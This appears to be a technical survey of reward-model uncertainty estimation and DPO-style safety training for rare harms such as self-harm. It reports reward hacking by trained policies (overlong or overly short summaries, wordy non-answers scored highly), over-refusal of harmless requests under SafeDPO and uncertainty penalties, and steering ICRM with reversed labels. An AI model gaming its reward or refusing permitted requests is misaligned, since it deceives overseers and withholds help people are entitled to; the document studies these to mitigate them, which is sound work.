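Uncertainty estimates can help because training favours the responses that score highest, and many high scores are too high by chance. These errors are largest where labels are few. An ordinary reward model's score doesn't show whether the model learned from thousands of similar examples or from none. An uncertainty estimate adds this information, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance which harms are rare.

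### Missing data and real disagreement

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few labels. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more labels reduce it. A prediction can also be uncertain because people disagree about the answer. Collecting more votes does not remove this disagreement, which is called aleatoric uncertainty.

Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that annotators prefer Response A, according to a reward model with parameters $\theta$. The variance of a single vote $y$ then splits into two parts:

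$$\text{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta(p_\theta)}_{\text{too few labels}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose two reward models fit the labels equally well. For one pair of responses, both models predict a 50% chance that annotators prefer response A. For another pair, one model predicts 95% and the other 5%. In both cases, the average prediction is 50% and the total variance of the label is 0.25. For the first pair, all of the variance is expected disagreement among people. For the second, 0.20 of it comes from the difference between the models, so more labels would help.

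*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zürich comparison of uncertainty methods, assumes that every response has one true score and that human disagreement affects only the votes. Any uncertainty about the score then comes from limited data. Other researchers treat the score itself as random, which better suits contested subjects such as hate speech. A developer who confuses uncertainty from limited data with uncertainty from disagreement may spend the labelling budget on questions that people will never settle.

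### Three ways to estimate uncertainty

An **ensemble** is several reward models trained for the same task. Developers use the average of the models' scores as the final score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Because training many full models takes a lot of compute, developers often share one language model across the ensemble and train only a small output head or a set of added matrices (LoRA) for each member. A variant that takes less compute switches off random parts of a single network and records how much the score changes.

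The Bradley–Terry scores of different ensemble members can differ by a constant, which inflates the standard deviation across members without affecting the ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on $(r(x,A)+r(x,B))^2$, which pulls the two scores in each pair toward equal distances on either side of zero. *RewardUQ* includes the same correction.

**A Bayesian last layer.** This method trains one linear layer on top of a fixed embedding $z$ and estimates how precisely the data determine its weights. The uncertainty of a score is

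$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in training pair $i$. The weight $w_i$ is $p(1-p)$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method assumes small weights before seeing data. The matrix $H$ records how much the training pairs differed in each direction. With a single feature that differs by 1 in every pair, and 80% of annotators in agreement, the formula gives 0.5 for 25 comparisons and 0.05 for 2,500. These are the standard errors from the earlier example.

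The formula also detects the problem with the 100 self-harm pairs, in which the safer response always named a crisis line, refused the request and asked whether the user was safe. Let each feature be 1 if present and 0 if not, with $\lambda=0.01$ and every $w_i=1$. A response with all three features has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with only the crisis line has an uncertainty of 8.2, because the pairs never show what the crisis line contributes on its own. This works only if the embedding represents the features separately. If a response with a crisis line and concealment tips has nearly the same embedding as a good response, its uncertainty will be low.

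**The Bayesian non-negative reward model.** Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, make both the features and their weights uncertain:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k,\qquad \theta_k\ge 0,\;\Phi_k\ge 0$$

Each $\theta_k$ measures how strongly a response shows factor $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is that factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. To represent ambiguity in the preferences, the network predicts a probability distribution for each $\theta_k$ instead of one value. A distribution over each $\Phi_k$ represents what the model has not learned. Training also favours values near zero, so that most factors drop out.

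Duan and colleagues intend this to remove false cues such as length, and they report less reward hacking and better robustness to unfamiliar data. The same pressure could backfire for a rare harm. A factor that matters in only 20 training pairs has little to keep its weight above zero, so training might discard it along with the false cues. The factors also can't subtract from the score, so concealment tips can lower it only if the network learns to reduce the other factors when such tips appear.

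### How the estimators compare

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, random dropout and a Bayesian last layer. It trains them on three preference datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tests them on RewardBench.

Each method gives a range around every score. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. Suppose Response A scores 1.5, Response B scores −0.5, and each range extends two standard deviations on either side of the score. If both standard deviations are 0.4, the ranges are 0.7 to 2.3 and −1.3 to 0.3, so the prediction is confident. If both are 0.6, the ranges overlap, so it isn't. The main measure increases with confident correct predictions and decreases with confident mistakes.

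The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small heads on one training dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for these two methods, which leave the language model unchanged. Both did much better when they started from an existing reward model. That model had been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, so part of the improvement may come from the additional labels.

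Calibration was similar across methods. The predicted preference probabilities usually differed from the observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the error in the upper and lower bounds was usually below 4 points. But the second measure counts only bounds that are too narrow, so a method that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would have no error.

These results are of limited use for choosing a method for rare harms. *RewardUQ* averages its results over chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and even its smallest training dataset is large. It also doesn't train policies, so it doesn't show which estimates would prevent reward hacking.

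### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate is to lower the reward by a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$\tilde r=\mu-k\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose one response scores 2.0 ± 1.5 and another 1.6 ± 0.2. With $k=1$, the first falls to 0.5 and the second to 1.4, so the order reverses. It reverses whenever $k$ is above about 0.31. The first response may really be better, but training no longer risks moving the policy towards it on weak evidence.

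Researchers have also used the plain average, the lowest score in the ensemble, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\tau\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]\;\approx\;\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and the expectation is over the possible scores of one response. The formula is the same soft minimum as in RVPO, but across reward models instead of criteria. As $\tau$ falls, it moves from the average towards the lowest score.

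In the derivation, an opponent replaces the estimated distribution of scores with a worse one but incurs a penalty, proportional to $\tau$, for moving away from it. The variance version is exact if the scores are normally distributed. With $\tau=0.5$, the two responses above get −0.25 and 1.56.

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the opposite sign, which raises the reward for uncertain responses to about $\mu+\sigma^2/2\tau$. They average over the possible scores in the exponential formula for the best policy. A high score raises the exponential more than an equally low score reduces it, so uncertainty raises the average. Probability theory alone therefore doesn't require a penalty. The developer has to decide that overrating a response does more harm than underrating one, which is a reasonable choice for safety.

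The variance approximation can also penalise too much. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. With $\tau=0.25$, the exact formula gives −1.6, while the approximation gives about −4.5, well below the lowest score of −2. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the full shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

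### Restricting changes to the policy

Banerjee and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the KL penalty. Ordinary PPO charges the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$, at the same rate for every response. Their version multiplies the charge by the variance of the score, so that training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

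Doubling the probability of the response that scored 2.0 ± 1.5 incurs a penalty of 2.25 × ln 2, or about 1.56 points. For the response that scored 1.6 ± 0.2, the penalty is about 0.03. The penalty is meant to keep uncertain responses near their original probability rather than make them less likely. If the original policy often gave dangerous advice about a rare harm, the penalty could preserve that behavior.

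To test the method, they trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the new penalty. The rewards and variances came from their ensemble of ten heads, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. After training, 29% of the ordinary PPO policies were worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% of those trained with the penalty. The average reward was 0.31 with ordinary PPO and 0.34 with the penalty, a difference that was not statistically significant.

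The comparison may favour the new method, which appears to add protection without any drawback. In the published algorithm, ordinary PPO gives the KL penalty a weight of 1. The ensemble's average variance on RewardBench responses was above 4. If the variance was similar on GPT-2's responses, the new method also used a much stronger penalty overall, which could have steadied the results without any information about which scores were uncertain. A fairer test would give both methods the same average penalty.

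The other experiments used judge models that gave each text a range of scores representing how much people would disagree about its aesthetic value. For a Mistral policy judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share that ended up worse than the start fell from 36% to 7%. The ranges represent real disagreement rather than missing labels, so these results are weak evidence about label sparsity.

### Adapting to a few examples

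Uncertainty also matters when a developer gets a few labels for a new harm and wants to use them without retraining. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduces ICRM, a reward model that takes labelled pairs as input examples before it scores a response. During training, each input contained 1 to 16 such pairs.

ICRM gives each response a utility and a confidence. The difference in utility determines the predicted chance that A beats B, as in a Bradley–Terry model. The confidence values determine how tightly a probability distribution clusters around that prediction. Training rewards accurate predictions but also pulls the distribution towards a uniform one, with a force that weakens as the number of examples $N$ grows. For a single training pair, the best prediction is

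$$\mu^*=\frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. With $\lambda=0.1$, this is 92% for one example and 99.4% for 16. In Bradley–Terry terms, the best-fitting gaps are 2.4 and 5.1. An ordinary reward model has no such limit.

Hong and colleagues tested ICRM on the safety part of RM-Bench. The table shows its accuracy, with standard deviations over four runs.

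| Examples supplied | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% ± 15.4 |
| 2 | 91.3% ± 0.9 |
| 8 | 91.7% ± 0.2 |
| 32 | 91.1% ± 4.1 |
| 64 | 95.4% ± 0.5 |

More examples improved the results and generally made them steadier, although the spread rose again with 32 examples. A fixed Bradley–Terry model reached 96.0% without any examples, so ICRM had no advantage on ordinary safety questions. ICRM may be more useful for a harm or standard that the fixed model never learned, but RM-Bench doesn't separate harms by how rare they are.

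The same flexibility makes ICRM vulnerable to wrong labels. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels so that the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, ICRM's judgments matched the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy. When a rare harm has only a few labels, a couple of wrong ones could have a large effect.

ICRM's confidence may also reflect the number of examples more than their relevance. At the theoretical optimum for a single pair, confidence depends only on $N$ and fixed settings, so 16 examples about fraud would give as much confidence in a score for self-harm as 16 examples about self-harm. A trained network has to fit many pairs at once and may learn to account for relevance. For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues multiply a response's utility by ICRM's confidence, a method they tested only on mathematics. It would be a poor rule for a safety reward,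 because low confidence raises a negative score by moving it towards zero.

### Choosing what to label next

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide which responses people should label. One standard method picks the comparison whose answer would reveal the most about the reward model's parameters:

$$\text{information gain}=H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]$$

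where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits. When both reward models predict 50%, the gain is zero, because neither would learn anything from another vote. When one predicts 95% and the other 5%, the gain is about 0.71 bits. By contrast, a developer who picks pairs with an average prediction near 50% can't distinguish these cases and may collect many votes on contested questions.

The 100 self-harm pairs show how much labeling this could save. The uncertainty for a response with only the crisis line was 8.2. Another 1,000 pairs of the same kind would leave that uncertainty unchanged, while a single new pair in which the responses differ only in the crisis line would cut it to about 1.0.

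*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the computation needed for this selection. Its method tracks uncertainty in a small set of directions in the network's parameters instead of training an ensemble, and updates that uncertainty after each answer. It can then sample as many plausible reward models as needed. The method learned from comparisons about as efficiently as four other Bayesian methods or better, and ran much faster. The tests used simulated control tasks, with no language or harm categories. *RewardUQ* lists several projects that use uncertainty to choose preference labels for language models.

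Selecting pairs by uncertainty can help with a rare harm only if the unlabelled data contains examples of it. If 2% of 50,000 pairs concern self-harm, there are 1,000 to choose from. The developer should also label a few random pairs from each category, because the method skips responses that the reward model confidently gets wrong.

### When reward models share an error

Confident errors are the main weakness of all these methods. If every model in an ensemble makes the same mistake, their agreement makes the estimated uncertainty low, and the penalty doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose each model's score for a response is typically off by 1.5 points, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.9. The typical spread between the models is only about 0.47. In the earlier example, the first response's penalised score would be 1.53 instead of 0.5, so it would still rank above the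 second response, which scores 1.4.

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five, whose members either shared one pretraining run or each had their own. Both kinds of ensemble reduced reward hacking compared with single models, and those with separate pretraining reduced it more. Taking the lowest of the five scores generally worked less well than taking the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation.

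None of the ensembles eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, policies trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused set answer formats. In one case, every member of an ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. The members had learned the same false cue from the same preference data, despite their different pretraining.

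Later work has mostly made uncertainty easier to use and reduced the compute needed to estimate it. The small heads and Bayesian last layers in *RewardUQ* need only one language model, and the paper's results suggest starting from a good reward model. Hahami and colleagues relate the size of the penalty to the KL weight. But sharing one language model gives up separate pretraining, the source of variety that helped most in 2023. A Bayesian last layer measures uncertainty about the weights on its embedding but does not account for errors in the embedding itself.

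When safety labels are scarce, the models in an ensemble are more likely to share errors. If annotators reward any response with a US hotline number, as some did in OpenAI's experiment, every model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. Disagreement among the models can identify responses whose scores the labels don't settle, but it can't detect errors in the labels themselves.

### Whether a penalty leads to over-refusal

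An uncertainty penalty could also make a policy refuse too often. Refusals are short and similar, and the reward model's training data includes many examples across all harms, so the model can score them with little uncertainty. Helpful replies about a rare harm vary more and have fewer labels. Suppose Response A scores 1.5 ± 1.0 and a curt refusal scores 0.8 ± 0.1. With $k=1$, subtracting the uncertainty gives rewards of 0.5 and 0.7, so training favours the refusal even though its average score is lower.

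The penalty makes the policy avoid a rare topic only if responses that avoid the topic have more certain scores than responses that engage with it. If all the responses to a prompt have equally uncertain scores, the penalty lowers their rewards by the same amount, which cancels out in GRPO.

There is little direct evidence on whether penalizing uncertainty causes over-refusal. Banerjee and colleagues compare their policies by reward, which doesn't measure how often the policies refuse. In principle, their method should be less likely to cause over-refusal than subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward, because it aims to keep uncertain responses near their original probability. A developer could test for over-refusal by training with and without the penalty and comparing how often the resulting models refuse harmless requests in each harm category.

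If the penalty causes refusals, it may also prolong the shortage of labels. A policy that avoids replies with uncertain scores on self-harm prompts produces fewer of the responses that most need labels. The developer would then have to collect those responses from an earlier version of the policy or from another model.

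## Training on safety labels without a reward model

An uncertainty penalty still depends on a learned score, but a developer can avoid the score by training the policy directly on the safety labels.

The case for training directly on safety labels is strongest if the learned score is the source of the instability. Without a reward model, the policy can't exploit the errors that a particular reward model happened to learn. Training is also much simpler. Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model, a value model and a multiplier that changes during training, while the simplest methods below need only the policy and a frozen copy of it.

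These methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from the formula for the best attainable policy, $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\tau)$, and solves it for the score. The result is $r(y)=\tau\ln\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels and the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward model:

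$$-\log\sigma\left(\tau\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\tau\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

In the earlier example with $\tau=0.5$, the untrained policy gave Response A 90% of the time and Response B 10%. If DPO cuts B to 0.2%, the gap inside the brackets is 2, as if a reward model had scored A 2 points higher. DPO trains only on stored pairs, so the policy doesn't have to write new responses.

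### Adding binary safety labels

If annotators choose the more helpful response, ordinary DPO will favour Response B, which gives the concealment tips. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, combine these helpfulness preferences with a binary safety label for each response. Safe RLHF kept the average cost under a limit, but SafeDPO aims for a policy that never gives an unsafe response. A penalty $C$ on unsafe responses connects this goal to the usual objective:

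$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-C\,s(x,y)\big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is helpfulness, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big((r-Cs)/\tau\big)$.

Suppose A and B have helpfulness scores of 0.5 and 2.0, and the untrained policy again gives B 10% of the time. Training raises B's probability to 69% with no penalty and to 23% with a penalty of 1. It lowers B's probability to 4% with a penalty of 2 and to 0.01% with a penalty of 5. As the penalty grows without limit, the probability of every unsafe response approaches zero, and the probability of each safe response depends on the helpfulness and original probabilities of the safe responses.

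Kim and colleagues prove this assuming that helpfulness scores have upper and lower limits and that the untrained policy gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. The second assumption is mild because a refusal counts as safe. Their proof also gives a penalty that is large enough. For example, if helpfulness scores span 4 points and the untrained policy is safe at least 10% of the time, a penalty of about 8.6 keeps unsafe responses below one in 1,000.

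A developer can't put an infinite penalty into a loss, but its effect on a pair is simple: any safe response beats any unsafe one. SafeDPO therefore edits the dataset before training:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

In the self-harm pair, A and B swap places. DPO then runs on the edited data, with an optional margin $\Delta$ for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the best policy. In their experiments, safety was already high without the margin, and a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness.

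The SafeDPO experiments used about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and about 3,000 test prompts. The Safe RLHF project's cost model rated about 97% of SafeDPO's responses safe, and GPT-4 rated all of them safe. Human annotators found SafeDPO about as safe as Safe RLHF, which is a much more complex procedure. The average safety scores were 0.943 for SafeDPO and 0.932 for Safe RLHF, compared with 0.43 for a policy trained only to imitate example answers.

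XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, shows what this safety cost:

| Training method | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness, without pairs that preferred an unsafe response | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

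Deleting the preference pairs that favored unsafe responses helped only a little, so the policy needs examples that rank a safe response above an unsafe one. SafeDPO responded safely to all 200 harmful requests but refused 31 of the 250 harmless ones, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict constraint, which makes the policy cautious about harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

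Dropping pairs with two unsafe responses could remove much of the data on a rare harm. If such pairs were as common as in Llama 2's safety data (35%), a category with 100 pairs would lose 35 of them, which contain 70 labels on unsafe responses.

### Matching a ratio of probabilities

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, reach SafeDPO's loss by another route. They show that the best policy for a given penalty must satisfy

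$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p(A\succ B)}{p(B\succ A)}\right)^{1/\tau}e^{-C(s_A-s_B)/\tau}$$

where $p(A\succ B)$ is the probability that annotators find A more helpful. The frozen policy supplies the first ratio on the right, the preferences supply evidence about the second, and the safety labels determine the last factor. Training can therefore adjust the policy until its own ratio matches the target. Statisticians call this density ratio matching.

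BSO measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, a type of distance that is zero only when the two ratios are equal. One of the many such divergences gives exactly SafeDPO's loss, with the penalty $C$ as the margin. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, all of them lead to the same best policy.

In practice the choice matters because it determines how much each pair influences training. For a pair in which a safe response should beat an unsafe one, let $u$ be the gap inside the brackets of the DPO loss, and let $R=e^{C-u}$. $R$ is large when the policy is still far short of the required margin. SafeDPO gives the pair a weight of $R/(1+R)$, which never exceeds 1. Nguyen and colleagues prefer

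$$\frac{R^{1+\lambda}+R^{-\lambda}}{4}$$

which has no upper limit. Both weights are 0.5 when $R=1$. At $R=100$ the first is 0.99, while the second, with $\lambda=0.2$, is about 63.

BSO had a better combination of safety and helpfulness than Safe RLHF and SafeDPO on each of two small models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on the same PKU-SafeRLHF data.

Giving the same safety labels more weight helps only up to a point. The theory suggests that larger penalties should keep making the policy safer, but on the smaller model, Nguyen and colleagues got the best results with $C=30$, and safety fell from $C=40$ onwards. The weight grows exponentially with the penalty, so large values make training unstable. Even at $C=30$, the published formula gives a safe–unsafe pair an initial weight of about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair with matching safety labels. Their cap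 on the size of each update probably prevents much of the damage. When they raised $\lambda$ to 0.6 or 1.0, safety and helpfulness both dropped sharply.

### A separate margin for each harm

SafeDPO and BSO apply one margin to every kind of harm, so a good average can still hide a category that fails.

Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, set a separate safety constraint for each harm category, so that good results on fraud can't make up for bad results on self-harm. Each category also has its own margin. In SafeDPO's notation, the single $\Delta$ becomes a $\Delta_k$ for category $k$, and a safe–unsafe pair in that category has a loss of roughly

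$$-\log\sigma(u-\Delta_k)$$

While the policy still gives unsafe responses in a category, its margin rises and training pushes harder on that category's pairs. Once the policy catches up, the margin falls. A standard way to enforce such a constraint, similar to Safe RLHF's multiplier, is

$$\Delta_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\Delta_k+\eta(f_k-\epsilon)\big)$$

where $f_k$ is the share of unsafe responses in the category, $\epsilon$ is the share the developer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the speed of the change.

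Suppose the developer accepts an unsafe rate of 2% and sets $\eta$ to 10. If 12% of self-harm responses and 1% of fraud responses are unsafe, the self-harm margin rises by 1 and the fraud margin falls by 0.1. After three such increases, the self-harm margin is 3. For a pair with a gap of 2, the push on the policy is then about six times as strong as with no margin.

Cat-DPO trains one policy on every pair, whereas DR-IRL divides the labels among seven reward models. Cat-DPO's policy can therefore use what it learns about fraud to improve its responses about self-harm.

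Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six other preference-training methods on two base models. They report better average helpfulness and harmlessness, less variation in safety between categories, and a smaller gap between the best and worst category, but their abstract doesn't give the size of these changes. The gap could have shrunk because the best category got worse, but the higher average harmlessness suggests that this isn't the main explanation.

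The gap between the best and worst categories also depends on the number of test prompts. If a policy had the same true failure rate of 6% in all 19 of PKU-SafeRLHF's categories and was tested on 50 prompts in each, the best and worst measured rates would still typically differ by about 12 percentage points by chance. A developer can check for this by testing whether the same category remains the worst on new prompts.

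#### Estimating failures in a rare category

The adaptive margin has the same problem during training. Suppose the policy fails on 4% of self-harm prompts and the developer accepts 2%. A sample of 25 responses would contain no failures 36% of the time, and the margin would then fall when it should rise. With 1,000 responses, this error would almost never happen.

People can't label 1,000 responses per category every time the margin changes, so a developer would probably need a judge model. This brings back a learned scorer, but its errors do less damage here than they would if its scores were the reward. If the judge fails to detect a harm, the margin is too small, but the labelled pairs still determine which response the model is trained to prefer.

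A developer could avoid the judge by checking how often the policy still favours the unsafe response in the stored pairs. With only 20 pairs, however, the policy may learn those responses but still fail on others, and the margin would then relax too early.

### What happens when labels are scarce

DPO removes the reward model but still relies on the labels to determine what the policy learns. Like a reward model, a policy can fit the earlier set of 100 self-harm pairs by learning any one of the features that the safer responses share. Policies from two training runs could then respond differently to a new self-harm prompt. This instability would be in the policy itself, so a developer can't reduce it by averaging several scores.

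*CompassDPO* (2026) links a similar problem to conflicting training updates, which can tie the policy's safety to patterns specific to the dataset. The method weakens updates that conflict with the overall direction of the safety training. On outside tests, it had the lowest average rate of successful harmful requests among the DPO methods compared. But a correct label for a rare harm may also conflict with that direction, so the method could weaken updates that teach an exception, such as that more detailed responses are safer for self-harm.

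Other projects use the existing pairs more efficiently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) orders the pairs by difficulty and updates the normally frozen copy of the policy during training. With 75% of the data, this method matched the baseline's safety. *DOG-DPO* (Nian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses pairs that differ from one another in the language model's internal representation. Training on 11% of the pairs recovered most of the safety gains from the full data.

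These results suggest that many safety pairs are redundant, so a developer may need fewer labels than dataset sizes imply. However, both methods only choose or order existing pairs, so they can't provide a missing example of a crisis line followed by concealment tips.

Wrong safety labels are also a serious problem for SafeDPO's editing rules. Suppose a category has 100 pairs like the self-harm example, in which annotators found the unsafe response more helpful. If they mistakenly mark five of the unsafe responses as safe, those pairs keep their original order and teach the policy to prefer the unsafe response. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BSO inherits errors from noisy, incomplete or biased labels.

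*Every Sample Counts* (2026) doesn't need pairs because it raises the probability of refusals to unsafe prompts. This could help a developer who has single examples but no comparisons. For the self-harm prompt, a refusal is useful only if it also offers support, so the examples would have to include support.

### Responses outside the dataset

Training on a fixed dataset can't correct an unsafe response that the dataset doesn't contain. DPO's loss depends on how the probabilities of two stored responses change relative to each other, so both probabilities can fall while the loss improves. Suppose the policy initially gives the preferred response, A, 30% of the time and the rejected response, B, 10% of the time, and training cuts these to 15% and 0.1%. With $\tau=0.5$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. But about 25 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody labelled,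 and some of those may be unsafe.

The proofs behind these methods don't rule this out for a real dataset. BSO's proof assumes that the data cover every possible response. If they did, the labels would also constrain the probability of the new responses. But 20 pairs about self-harm cover very few responses, so the policy has to generalise from those to the rest.

*SafeDPO* provides some evidence that this can work, since its policies were safe on nearly all test prompts not used in training. But those prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and disguised requests are a harder test. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes research suggesting that DPO teaches a model to suppress rather than remove harmful behaviour learned in earlier training, which may explain why disguised requests can bring it back.

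A DPO policy contains a score for every response, $\tau\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This score comes from the same limited labels, and ordinary DPO never uses it to check new responses during training. To correct new failures, a developer has to sample responses from the current policy, get safety labels for them and train again. Failures become rarer in those samples as the policy gets safer.

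## Where the approaches disagree and what the evidence says

When failures on self-harm prompts become too rare to collect, a developer must rely on what the policy learned from other harms. Some remedies work only if that learning carries over to self-harm prompts, while others are worth using only if it doesn't. The choice of remedy also depends on whether more labels would help at all, and researchers often judge remedies by tests that may not predict how a trained policy behaves.

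### Whether safety carries over from common harms to rare ones

Partial pooling, shared networks with separate heads and Cat-DPO's single policy all depend on labels for common harms being informative about rare ones. If those labels help little with rare harms, a developer gains more from separate models, targeted data or written rules.

The broadest evidence for carry-over comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. A language model wrote both the conversations, which covered 15 traits in 12 subject areas, and the criteria for grading the answers. These conversations made up 5% of the training mix. The researchers trained a comparison model with the same amount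 of computing, using ordinary training data in place of these conversations.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in its training, covering deception, reward hacking, health and other subjects. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In another run, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the 5%, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. When they kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant gain on ten representative evaluations. So the improvement came from what they rewarded, not just from the new conversations.

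However, a trait such as truthfulness differs from a harm category because it applies to any subject, so practice on medical questions can plausibly help with questions about code. Scoring a reply about self-harm takes knowledge of that subject, such as whether more detail makes the reply safer. Caution about risks might make a policy more careful with the prompt, but it isn't enough to determine which of two careful replies is better.

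The closest thing to a test on a specific harm is the mental-health result. A model trained without any health or science conversations in the 5% still improved on mental-health evaluations, including one that measures disallowed responses. But OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training, so the model had probably already learned a lot about the subject. The new training may have made it apply that knowledge more often, which wouldn't help with a harm that earlier training hadn't covered.

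Some of the improvement also came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, from 7% to 40% on an evaluation about emotional reliance, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, since the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only answers where neither model refused.

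Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, directly tested whether safety training on one category of harm carries over to others. They started with a version of Mistral-7B that had no safety training and gave harmful responses more than 90% of the time. They trained it on 500 helpfulness examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many harms for some models. For eight others, they covered only harassment or only illegal acts, and the researchers removed any examples that also involved a chosen second category, such as weapons or misinformation.

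All eight narrowly trained models became much safer, including on the category that the researchers had removed. The least safe of them gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model, but more than a third of its responses were still harmful. Models trained on the same number of examples covering many harms were safer. Narrow training therefore greatly reduced harmful responses in the removed category but did not eliminate them, at least for a model learning to refuse harmful requests for the first time. The experiment used example answers and no reward model.

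Kumar and colleagues report results for harms that were rare but not absent in training. They grouped the categories that each made up less than 5% of their training prompts. After ordinary DPO, 29.7% of responses in these categories were harmful, compared with 16.5% in the more common ones. Their curriculum method cut the rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. The gap shrank from 13.2 points to 3.1, but responses in the rare categories were still harmful about 1.7 times as often, down from 1.8. The experiment didn't vary how much data each category had, so some of the rare categories may simply be harder.

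Studies of the internals of language models find some components shared across harms and others specific to one kind. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removes parameters chosen with examples of one harm, tests the effect on another, and concludes that different harms share a mechanism. But these tests were limited to cases with at least 50 examples, because using fewer often damaged the model. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) separates a general harm signal from the part specific to each category. The specific parts also affected whether the model treated a request as harmful and whether it refused, so the general signal alone doesn't explain safe behaviour.

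A developer could measure directly how much labels from common categories help with a rarer one. For self-harm, they could train one reward model on every other category and several more on 25, 100, 400 or more self-harm labels alone, then test them all on self-harm pairs labelled by people. If the first model matches the one trained on 100 self-harm labels, the other categories help about as much as 100 self-harm labels would. The test pairs should include difficult replies, such as one that gives a crisis line and then concealment tips. Each category would need its own test.

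### Whether the shortage is of labels or of agreement

Collecting data, choosing pairs by uncertainty and pooling categories are all based on the assumption that scores are unstable because labels are missing. Written rules, including the changeable definitions that CSRM takes as input, can also help when people disagree about what counts as harm.

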